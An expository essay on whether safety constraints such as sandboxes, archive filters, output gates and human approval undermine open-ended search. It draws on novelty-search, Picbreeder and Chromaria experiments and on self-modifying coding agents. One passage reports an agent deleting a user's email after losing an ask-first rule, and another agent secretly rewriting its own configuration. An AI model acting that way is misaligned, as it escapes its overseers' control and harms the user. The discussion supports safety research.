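# Do Safety Constraints Defeat the Purpose of Open-Ended Search?

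## Open-ended search and the ways to constrain it

Open-ended search is a family of algorithms that keep producing new artifacts without a fixed final goal. These artifacts may be programs, robot controllers, images, proofs, or tasks for other programs to solve. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in a computer. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it, partly in the hope of automating research itself. People run an open-ended search because it may find something nobody could have specified. For the same reason, nobody can guarantee in advance what it will produce, and some of its artifacts might do harm. Researchers disagree about whether designers can limit the search, filter its artifacts, or require human approval without defeating its purpose.

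### Directed and open-ended search

Most machine learning is directed search. The designer writes down one objective, a number that measures how good a candidate is, and an algorithm adjusts the candidate until the number stops improving. In image classification, a standard example, the designer wants a program that labels pictures correctly, and training increases its accuracy, which is very nearly the same thing.

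Tierra, an artificial-life system that Thomas Ray described in 1991, has no objective of that sort. Ray wrote one small program that copies itself, released it into a shared block of computer memory, and let imperfect copies compete there. No score measured progress toward a parasite, but parasites evolved that borrowed their neighbours' copying code, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, cite Tierra as typical of the artificial-life tradition, where the only goals are to survive and replicate.

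### The loop

Open-ended search systems differ in their details but repeat the same cycle. The system generates an artifact, usually by altering an earlier one, evaluates it, decides whether to keep it in an archive, and draws on the archive for the next alteration. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of each step in a system built to improve its own code.

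Its archive starts with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score, falls with the number of working offspring it already has, and never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature for itself, and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive; otherwise it is discarded. Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a test that asks for fixes to real software projects, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. Some of the gain came from small changes, such as an editing tool that replaces a piece of a file instead of the whole file.

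The archive does real work here. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that always modified its own latest working self, and it did worse, because one bad rewrite handicapped the rewrites after it. In the full system, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice dropped below its parent's score, at rounds 4 and 56, and later overtook everything before it. Those low scorers were stepping stones: artifacts that matter because they lead to a later one, whatever their own worth. (The scores carry noise, so part of a dip may be bad luck.)

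The Darwin Gödel Machine is not fully open-ended, because a fixed coding test steers it. Zhang and colleagues note that a truly open-ended process would let the tasks evolve as well. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure of whole clades to guide its search. A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for selecting parents and keeping the archive. This difference matters for safety because a search can remove any limit written into code it can rewrite. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

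### What counts as open-ended

Much of the recent literature adopts or disputes a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). In this definition, an observer watches a system produce artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if its sequence of artifacts is both novel and learnable.

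Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing only the artifacts up to time $t$. Novelty is then the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact; somewhere further on comes one that is harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

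$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Pick any artifact, and an observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better.

A television showing static meets only the learnability condition. The observer soon learns that the picture is random, and after that nothing gets any harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a research laboratory's papers meet both conditions for a student elsewhere who reads them. Quantum mechanics would astonish a student who knew only Newton's physics, but less so if the student had read the papers in between.

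Whether a system meets the definition depends on the time span as well as the observer. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training. Novelty then began to level off because the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network were limited. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. A search can therefore stop producing novelty even without safety rules. An open-ended search also doesn't have to explore the whole space. "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage," they write, and point out that programs of superhuman strength at Go turned out to have missed weaknesses that amateurs can learn to exploit. Excluding one region of the space therefore does not by itself end open-endedness. The effect depends on what the region contained and how many routes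 ran through it.

Usefulness is missing from all this. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can go on generating novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to measure the information that improvement requires. The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level $\rho$ is the least information about the unknown environment $\theta$ that suffices, on average, to choose an action $A$ earning at least $\rho$:

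$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta;A).$$

An environment counts as open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. For now, this definition covers only bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward.

### Why the designer's influence is indirect

In directed search, the designer encodes the goal in the algorithm almost unchanged. Open-ended search can drift away from what the designer wants, and Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which this can happen. The *ideal objective* is what the designer has in mind, which normally includes the unstated requirement that the results do no harm. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. If the search produces agents that learn, those agents also have *agent incentives*,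 the things they come to pursue.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels by treating biological evolution as if someone had run it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, not to be intelligent. Humans evolved anyway, but their goals differ from both the intended goal and the incentive. They pursue food, sex and other proxies that led to reproduction in the ancestral environment. When the environment changes, pursuing these proxies may no longer help humans survive or reproduce, as deaths from obesity and birth control show.

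An explicit incentive in open-ended search is therefore a guess about which pressures will, many generations later, produce something the designer wanted. Zhang and colleagues warn that if their own system's coding test fails to capture safety, the loop could amplify the mismatch from one generation to the next. Ecoffet and colleagues liken the designer to the regulator of an economy or a body that allocates research money, in that the designer sets conditions but does not choose the products. A safety rule is one more such condition, and its effects, wanted and unwanted, also emerge over generations.

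They also see some good in the drift, arguing that much of what people value in human life exists because humans stopped serving the reproductive incentive that shaped them. To illustrate the difficulty, they imagine two societies pursuing the same technology. In one, scientists can study anything and share everything, and some of what they share turns out to be a better weapon. In the other, a central agency directs the work and restricts what scientists may tell each other, and progress stalls. They say it is unclear how to design a system between the two.

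### Where a constraint can act

A designer can constrain the search at any point in the loop. The table shows where each main kind of constraint applies and what form, if any, it took in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Point in the loop | What the constraint does | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Space searched | Rules out some artifacts before the search generates them | Changes only to the agent's own Python code; the language model stays frozen |
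| Action during a trial | Limits what an artifact can affect while the system tests it | Isolated sandbox, limited network access, no changes to the host computer |
| Entry to the archive | Denies a tested artifact any descendants | The agent must run and still be able to edit code |
| Speed or complexity | Caps how fast artifacts change or how intricate they become | Time limit on each run, which caps resources and leaves novelty alone |
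| Release | Checks what leaves the search | The team put no evolved agent to work on real software |
| Human approval | Makes the search wait for a person's consent | None in advance; people monitored the changes and could trace every lineage |

Limits on the search space, trials and archive are search constraints because they change what the search can use. A check on results before release is an output gate, which does not change the archive.

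Limiting the space is the most ambitious of these, because it aims to prevent the dangerous artifact from ever existing, even in a test. Ecoffet and colleagues call the problem *selective discovery* and suggest a small benchmark for it. Novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects for behaviour unlike anything seen so far, would have to find as many new ways of moving as possible without once trying a movement that ends in a wall. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe.

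Zhu and Van Roy prove a result relevant to such limits, though it does not involve danger. The agent faces an endless row of switches and may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch has a hidden value with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is the sum of the values turned on, plus noise. Turning on an untested switch therefore lowers the reward by one point on average, and only about one in six switches has a positive value. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a guess at all the hidden values from its current beliefs and acts as though the guess were true. With no limit on the switches it considers, it always finds more switches with positive guessed values, and its expected reward goes to minus infinity. If the agent may use only the first $M$ switches, its average bit-equivalent can never exceed $M \log 2$, one yes-or-no decision per switch, however long it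 runs. If the number of switches it may use grows on a suitable schedule, useful information keeps growing in proportion to time, the best rate any agent can reach in that environment.

In this toy problem, a limit caps discovery if it is fixed, but not if it expands at the right pace. The designer has to set the expansion schedule by hand, and Zhu and Van Roy concede that this may make the method fragile in practice. They also leave open whether a different algorithm could work without a window.

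Constraining action during a trial mostly means using a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes sandboxing as limiting the ways an agent can directly influence the world, for example by blocking it from posting to the internet. A sandbox does not exclude any artifact from the archive, so an agent that would misbehave outside can still be the ancestor of one that would not. The drawback is that some artifacts show their value only in contact with the outside world, which the sandbox limits.

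Excluding an artifact from the archive also excludes everything that might have descended from it. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had admitted only agents at least as good as their parents, its best line of descent would have ended at round 4. The test it actually used was a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail check that an agent ran and could still edit code. The agents it discarded could not have modified themselves further. An output gate restricts the search far less, because a blocked artifact stays in the archive and can still have descendants. But it gives no protection against an artifact that does harm before release, or one whose danger the check fails to recognise.

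Sheth and colleagues suggest budgets on speed or complexity so that reviewers can keep up. Such budgets postpone discoveries without necessarily forbidding any, but a discovery postponed until after the money for computing runs out is lost. Human approval can be required at any of these points, and its particular weakness is that it relies on people. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that a search dependent on human input can become "intractably expensive", and suggest training models of human preferences to replace some of that input. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that decisions often come too fast for a person to check, and that people tend to trust AI systems more than is warranted.

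### The question, and who takes which side

Whether constraints defeat the purpose of open-ended search has to be judged separately for each constraint, by asking how many discoveries it prevents and of what kind. In principle, one would run the same search twice with the same amount of computation, with and without the constraint, and compare the results. The constrained run would lack whatever the rule excluded, along with its descendants, some of them harmless and valuable. But it would also use the saved computation to search elsewhere and might find things the unconstrained run missed, so the constraint could even produce a net gain in discoveries. The kind of loss matters as much as the number. Blocking the design of a poison is what a safety rule is for, and delaying an ordinary result that ten other routes also reach does little harm. A constraint would defeat the purpose of open-ended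 search only if it permanently cut off a large share of the discoveries nobody could have foreseen.

Constrained and unconstrained search are hardest to compare in dangerous domains, where the comparison matters most, because running the unconstrained search there is unsafe. Evidence has to come from domains where an unconstrained search does no harm, or from processes that nobody designed, such as evolution and culture.

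Some hold that constraints are incompatible with open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues describe, but reject, the view that safety mechanisms may end up ineffective or so restrictive that they undermine its core benefits. Experiments by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley lend support to that view, since they found that novelty search can reach a goal that direct pursuit of the goal misses. Others think open-ended search needs constraints. In 2014, Stanley and Lisa Soros listed a minimal criterion for reproduction among four conditions necessary for open-ended evolution. This is consistent with Stanley's work on novelty search because a minimal criterion, unlike a goal, only determines which artifacts may reproduce and doesn't give the search a direction. Hughes and colleagues also count human understanding and guidance among the minimum specifications of any open-ended system worth building.

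Zhang and colleagues' practice points to a compromise, in which the search runs freely inside a sandbox and the controls sit at its boundary. Sheth and colleagues answer that no arrangement can maximise safety, speed and novelty together, and that later artifacts may not be safe even if today's is judged to be. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that a system's ability to extend its own standards of evaluation makes it both open-ended and hard to constrain, so oversight and limits on self-modification have to be built in from the start. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues thought the experimental evidence did not yet show whether creativity and control can be reconciled.

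## The case that constraints defeat the purpose

The most pessimistic view is that creativity and control cannot be reconciled, because any rule strict enough to make an open-ended search safe also keeps it from its best discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reject this view but don't attribute it to anyone in particular. Most of the evidence for it comes from experiments on a related question, whether a search does better without a goal.

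The argument is that a valuable discovery usually comes at the end of a chain of earlier artifacts, or stepping stones, whose worth becomes clear only once the chain is complete. Whoever filters the search has to judge each artifact when it appears, using what people know at that moment. Some stepping stones will look useless or risky, and the filter will remove them along with everything that would have descended from them. The discoveries most exposed to this are the ones nobody could foresee, because nobody can recognise which artifacts lead to them. People run open-ended searches to find those discoveries.

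Under the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, an open-ended system will always go on to produce artifacts that are harder to predict for an observer whose knowledge has stopped growing. A filter that never changes is like such an observer, limited to what the designer knew when writing it. Designers can update the filter as the history grows, but the updated filter is still based on what has already happened. Sheth and colleagues similarly note that agents and their environment both change as the search runs, so safety guidance that worked early on may stop working. If nobody can tell where an artifact leads, the filter will admit some that lead to harm and reject some that lead to a cure.

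### Deception and novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and lets the high scorers reproduce with small random changes. In directed search the score, or fitness, measures closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that on hard problems this score often leads the search in the wrong direction, a fault they call deception. They illustrate it with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like moving away from the goal.

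Some researchers call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time, because selecting for higher scores leads to dead ends. The term had a more technical meaning when Goldberg introduced it in 1987. For example, simulated two-legged robots might earn points for the distance they cover. The first robots all fall over, and the ones that fall farthest get the most offspring. A robot that swings its legs back and forth has found something it needs for walking, but if it falls sooner than the others, the algorithm drops it.

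Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, had already proposed a remedy, which was to stop measuring progress and reward difference instead. The designer decides what counts as a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour can simply be the spot where the robot ends up. The algorithm runs each candidate, records its behaviour $x$, and computes its sparseness:

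$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ among the behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past novelties, and $k$ is a number the designer sets by experiment. Sparseness is the mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k=3$, a robot whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 6 scores 3, while a robot that stops in a corner where dozens have already stopped scores close to 0. If the score exceeds a threshold $\rho_{\min}$, the algorithm adds the candidate to the archive. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm uses the goal only to decide when to stop.

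Lehman and Stanley give several reasons why novelty search doesn't wander forever. Many controllers produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours than controllers. The number of simple behaviours is also limited. Once the search has collected several ways of falling over, a robot can score well for novelty only by staying upright for a while. They combined novelty search with NEAT, which evolves neural networks by starting with very small ones and gradually adding nodes and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

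### The maze experiments

The main test in *Abandoning Objectives* used a simulated robot in a walled maze. A small neural network steered the robot with input from six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that acted as a compass toward the goal. The objective-based version of NEAT scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. The novelty version scored it by how far its finishing point was from those of other robots. A third version picked parents at random. All other settings were the same.

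Lehman and Stanley used two maps, both with dead ends that lead close to the goal. On the hard map, a search has to explore places that score much worse before it can find the way to the goal. They ran each version 40 times on each map, with up to 250,000 evaluations (trials of one robot) per run.

| Map | How the algorithm chose parents | Runs that solved the maze | Mean evaluations to a solution |
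|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (successful runs) |
| Hard | Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 of 40 | not given |

(The paper later gives the objective's number of successes on the hard map as four.) Selecting parents by how close each robot came to the goal therefore worked no better there than selecting them at random. The finishing points show why, since they cluster in the dead ends under the objective but spread through the whole maze under novelty search. The networks that solved the medium map were also smaller under novelty search, averaging about 25 connections against 67 under the objective.

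Mazes with tempting dead ends are a favourable test of this claim, so Lehman and Stanley also tried it on the walking robot. Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the objective-based search. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, twice as far as the best from the objective-based search.

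In a second 2011 publication, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley evolved short programs to steer robots through 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than objective-based search did, and its advantage held as the shortest route to the goal grew longer. But every method did worse on longer routes, and none reliably solved mazes whose shortest route exceeded about 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley read the decline as tentative support for the idea that, beyond some level of complexity, trying to reach a specific goal from a random start may be futile. The chapter's broader thesis is that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves."

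### Re-evolving Picbreeder's images

In the mazes, an objective led the search astray. The website Picbreeder supplied more direct evidence that stepping stones go unrecognised. Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe it in *Picbreeder* as an online community whose members evolve images, share them, and continue evolving each other's. A user picks the appealing images from a small set and gets a new set of variations on them. A small network of mathematical functions produces each image by computing the brightness of every point from its position. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 images over seven years.

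Picbreeder as a whole had no goal, but it produced recognisable cars, butterflies, faces and, most famously, a skull, which took 74 generations. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users selected them for their own sake. People who arrive wanting a particular picture, such as a flower, mostly leave frustrated.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these images as objectives for separate searches. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm and image encoding but replaced the human user with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target, point by point. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

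| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Mean generations when matched | Connections: original / re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 7 / 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 16 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – | 12 / – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – | 75 / – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – | 57 / – |

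Runs that failed to find the Skull tried up to 4.5 million images each, while the lineage that led to the original involved roughly 1,100.

To check whether the matching score was at fault, Woolley and Stanley gave the algorithm the correct network for the simplest target and left only five connection weights to adjust. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

The score works when the structure is already in place. The researchers also point out that a stricter score would make matters worse. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a score that measures resemblance to an eye more accurately penalises them more heavily. The re-evolved networks are large for a similar reason. The score rewards each small patch that brings the picture closer to the target, so the network grows by accumulating patches and misses underlying regularities such as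 symmetry.

Woolley and Stanley did not rerun Picbreeder without a target to see whether the Skull would reappear. It almost certainly would not, since they call re-evolving it from scratch "virtually impossible" even for a person. The Skull is also one of thousands of images, and people singled it out after the fact. The experiment is good evidence that resemblance to a goal is a poor guide to its stepping stones, but it is not evidence that a free search would reach any given image. Woolley and Stanley accept this and suggest judging an algorithm by whether it keeps producing interesting things.

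### Whether constraint is possible at all

A more radical version of the pessimistic view holds that designers cannot effectively constrain an open-ended system, however much they are willing to give up. Ecoffet and colleagues take this doubt seriously. Open-ended searches often involve species or agents that adapt to each other, and small early differences can have large effects later. The starting conditions a designer controls are so far removed from the eventual products that predicting how changes to those conditions affect the products may be intractable. They reply that such searches may also have large-scale regularities that designers could learn to exploit.

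Their examples from biology support both sides. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads wrecked local ecologies without solving the problem, but breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. The fox breeders chose the parents in every generation, whereas the people who released the toads could not undo their one decision. If that difference explains the outcomes, it favours constraints that apply at every step of the search over those that only set the starting conditions.

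Sheth and colleagues report two failures of constraint in OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs for long periods with access to its user's accounts. In one, the user had told the agent to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the routine that compresses it dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues treat OpenClaw as a precursor of open-ended systems, so the cases are only suggestive. In both, the rule was text that the agent could lose or overwrite. The cases are a good argument against keeping a constraint inside the system it constrains, but they provide little evidence about limits that the agent cannot reach.

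Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the downside of control by imagining two societies, one with free research and one under a central agency. They offer the comparison as a metaphor, without data. The agency both directs everyone's work toward a single technology, which is an objective, and restricts what scientists may share, which is a constraint. The comparison doesn't show which of the two causes the harm. It also leaves out a society that lets scientists choose their own subjects but keeps a few weapon designs secret.

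### From objectives to constraints

The experiments have the same gap. An objective, as Lehman and Stanley put it, describes where people want the search to go, while a constraint rules out some places and leaves the search free to move among the rest. In the hard maze, the objective did harm by ranking robots on their distance from the goal, so in every generation robots stuck in a dead end near the goal had more offspring than robots that had set off on the long way round. A ban on one corner of the maze would not rank the robots, and novelty search could still spread through every other part.

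The claim that stepping stones often look nothing like what they lead to carries over, because it concerns how artifacts are related and holds however the search picks parents. It counts directly against any filter that admits artifacts for their quality or promise, including reviewers who approve only proposals that look worthwhile to them. Requiring each agent to match its parent's score is one such filter, and it would have cut off the Darwin Gödel Machine's best line.

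A filter against danger is a different case. It can misjudge the worth of everything it removes and still cost little, provided the useful descendants can be reached some other way. Think of artifacts as points and possible alterations as links between them. If $S$ is the set of starting artifacts and $F$ the set of forbidden ones, the constraint also removes

$$L(F)=\{v\notin F:\ \text{every path from } S \text{ to } v \text{ passes through } F\},$$

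the permitted artifacts that the search can reach only through forbidden ones. In a maze, forbidding a dead end leaves $L(F)$ empty, and forbidding the only gap in a wall puts everything behind it into $L(F)$. An objective removes no points at all. It spends the available computation in the wrong places. (A constraint can do that too, if the remaining route is so long that the computation runs out first.) The pessimistic argument needs $L(F)$ to be large for the constraints that safety would actually require. The mazes and Picbreeder don't measure this, so it needs separate evidence.

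Lehman and Stanley come closest to objecting to constraints as such when they describe other work on walking robots. Researchers often make the problem easier by requiring symmetrical movement or a fixed rhythm. Lehman and Stanley left out these restrictions, noting that they impose expectations on the search and rule out alternatives. But neither method in their walking experiment used the restrictions, so the results don't show how much they would have hurt the search. Lehman and Stanley also cite Miconi, an artificial-life researcher, who describes natural selection as a restriction on the scope and direction of search. This restriction keeps exploration close to the fittest individuals, so it too is a form of ranking.

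Two side experiments in the same paper limit the search itself. In one, the archive could hold only 250 behaviours, and each new entry replaced the oldest. Novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, in 38,324 evaluations on average, not significantly more than without the limit. In the other, Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grid sizes with 40 runs each, and only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite parts of the maze could count as the same, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Crude limits did little harm here as long as they kept distant places distinct. None of these limits barred the search from a region, though, so they are weak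 evidence about a safety rule that does.

Discarding some stepping stones also isn't enough to show that a filter defeats the purpose, because every search discards stepping stones. Novelty search lets only its high scorers reproduce. Picbreeder users pass over most of the images on the screen without knowing where they might have led, yet the site still produced cars and butterflies. By Woolley and Stanley's own standard, Picbreeder would still have been a success if it had lost the crescent and therefore the Skull. The pessimist can answer that pictures are easy to replace and that a missing cure might not be. That seems right, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that how much a constraint harms a search depends on the domain, not that constraints always defeat the purpose.

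Lehman and Stanley's own conclusion is also narrower. They write that artificial processes may produce things of unprecedented complexity only if people stop insisting on defining in advance what the discoveries should be. Ruling out a few discoveries still leaves the rest undefined. In *Abandoning Objectives* they warn readers against concluding that novelty search is simply "better" than pursuing an objective, and they suggest that a minimal criterion might make it more effective where the domain itself sets few limits. They had reason to think so, since novelty search almost stopped solving the hard maze once they opened its outer wall.

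## The case that open-ended search needs constraints

Opening the outer wall of the hard maze hurt novelty search so badly because a robot can always find somewhere new to stop on the ground outside. A robot that drives straight out and goes a little farther than the last one can easily outscore a robot that turns an unfamiliar corner in the corridors, so the search spends its trials on the open ground. Although the wall was part of the maze and not the algorithm, it had constrained the search by keeping the possible finishing points few enough to cover.

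Soros, Cheney and Stanley, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe the remedy that Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010. The algorithm first checks whether each robot meets a minimal criterion, such as having stayed inside the maze. It discards the robots that fail and selects among the rest by novelty alone. A robot that stays near the entrance passes, as does one that reaches the goal.

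People who think open-ended search needs constraints generalise from cases like this one. In most domains, the great majority of possible artifacts are useless, and they differ from one another as easily as good ones do. A search that rewards difference can therefore keep producing useless artifacts indefinitely unless something rules them out.

### Four conditions for open-ended evolution

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, turned the idea into a general hypothesis. They proposed that any open-ended evolutionary system, on Earth or in a computer, has to meet four conditions:

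1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no ceiling in principle.

The minimal criterion keeps a population from settling into trivial behaviour. On Earth, an organism has to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus, and a lineage that loses it ends. An artificial world can use a different criterion, as long as meeting it involves interacting with that world. Soros and Stanley warn that a criterion that is too easy will produce dull results, while one that is too demanding will restrict the search too much. The first individual must already meet the criterion, so somebody has to find one that does before evolution can begin.

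New ways of passing matter because a fixed set of them would run out. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees, and the trees came from the same evolutionary process. Soros and Stanley argue that a human designer could not write a series of tasks rich enough to continue without limit. A designer also could not choose each individual's interactions, because that would require knowing about opportunities that don't exist yet. The fourth condition leaves room for growth.

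Of the four conditions, only the minimal criterion is a restriction, and the others all require some kind of freedom. Soros and Stanley deliberately left out any measure of fitness that ranks individuals against each other because ranking can block promising paths, which is also the reasoning behind novelty search. They offer the conditions as hypotheses and leave open whether the four together would be enough.

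### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley tested the conditions in an artificial world they built, called Chromaria, which is a flat field of coloured pixels with a colourful border. Each inhabitant, or Chromarian, has a small image for a body and a neural network that steers it using a compass and the colours of the ground at its front edge. It gets one attempt to plant itself, which succeeds if its body matches the colours of the ground where it stands. If it succeeds, it can have offspring, and its body stays in place permanently, so its colours become part of the ground that later Chromarians can match. Successful planters take turns reproducing and are not ranked.

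The matching rule sorts every pixel into one of eight colours. If $b_c$ is the share of the body that has colour $c$, and $g_c$ the share of the ground under the sensors, the mismatch is

$$m=\sum_{c=1}^{8}|b_c-g_c|.$$

Soros and Stanley treat the mismatch $m$ as a score out of 8 and accept a planting when it is below 1, which means a match above 87.5%. A Chromarian that is half white and half blue, on ground that is 80% white and 20% blue, has a mismatch of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. That is a 92.5% match, so the planting is accepted, but a rule requiring 95% would reject it.

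Their 2014 experiment kept this rule and removed the second condition. In 10 of the 20 runs, Chromarians could not sense one another, so planted bodies never became new places to plant. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. The population spread and diversified in every normal run, but never grew beyond its initial state in the altered ones. The Chromarians' positions varied 2.5 to 3.4 times as much in the normal runs as in the altered runs. The criterion was equally strict in both worlds, so the stagnation came from the lack of new ways to meet it.

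Two years later, Soros and colleagues varied how strict the criterion was. They ran the world 50 times, each time from the same starting creature and for 350,000 reproductions. Ten of the runs had no criterion, so every Chromarian had offspring whatever it did.

To track the population, the researchers sorted the parents every 250 reproductions into 216 bins by the amounts of red, green and blue in their bodies. They then counted the separate clusters, or "disjoint components", that the filled bins formed. A single cluster can mean that the population has settled on a few colours or spread across all of them, so they also counted the bins filled at any point during a run.

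| Match required | Runs | Bins filled, of 216 | Average number of clusters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 | The world barely changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 | Colours spread in an orderly way |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 | Behaviour became most diverse |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.16 | Chaos, then a complete halt |

Under the 95% rule, a Chromarian whose colours differed much from the magenta, blue and white of the starting creature could not plant. Successful planters then covered the ground with more of the same colours, so newcomers had just as little room to differ. At 87.5%, the population reached three and a half times as many bins while the number of clusters hardly rose, so it moved through the colours much faster without scattering.

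The runs with no criterion looked the liveliest at first but ended in stagnation. Mutation breaks some controllers in every generation, and a criterion keeps Chromarians that never try to plant from reproducing and passing on the fault. Without one, these Chromarians reproduced like any others, and broken controllers accumulated until none in the breeding population tried to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded. Many crashed into walls instead. No new bodies appeared on the ground, and the world stopped changing. In the runs with a criterion, however strict, the number of successful planters rose steadily and roughly doubled.

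The count of colour bins doesn't capture any of this. The dead worlds scored as well on it as the best living ones, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison of searches that only counts how many different things each one finds.

Soros and colleagues conclude that a minimal criterion is necessary and works best when it is neither too loose nor too strict. The necessity claim needs some care because the runs without a criterion dropped several requirements at once: Chromarians no longer had to match the ground, move for the first 25 time steps before planting, or ask to plant at all. The colour rule may have contributed little. Two sets of colour shares can never differ by more than 2 in total, so if the 2016 thresholds use the same scale as the 2014 one, a 75% match required only that body and ground have some colour in common. On that reading, requiring bare competence kept the worlds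 alive, and tightening the colour rule beyond that mostly reduced the range of colours, from 216 bins to 178.5 and then to 51.

The experiment also shows why a filter's pass rate is a poor guide to how much it hinders evolution. Soros and colleagues note that a criterion can be very strict even when many individuals meet it, because the population adapts to it. Someone who saw only how many Chromarians passed under the 95% rule would not have noticed that evolution had almost stopped. Some of the lost progress may only have been delayed, since the researchers think longer runs could partly make up for an overly strict criterion.

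### Criteria that move with the search

Chromaria's matching threshold stayed fixed for the whole run. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) instead evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them, and each population serves as the test for the other. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The algorithm doesn't measure novelty or keep an archive of past novelties. A single run still produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them, and the mazes became more complex as the run went on.

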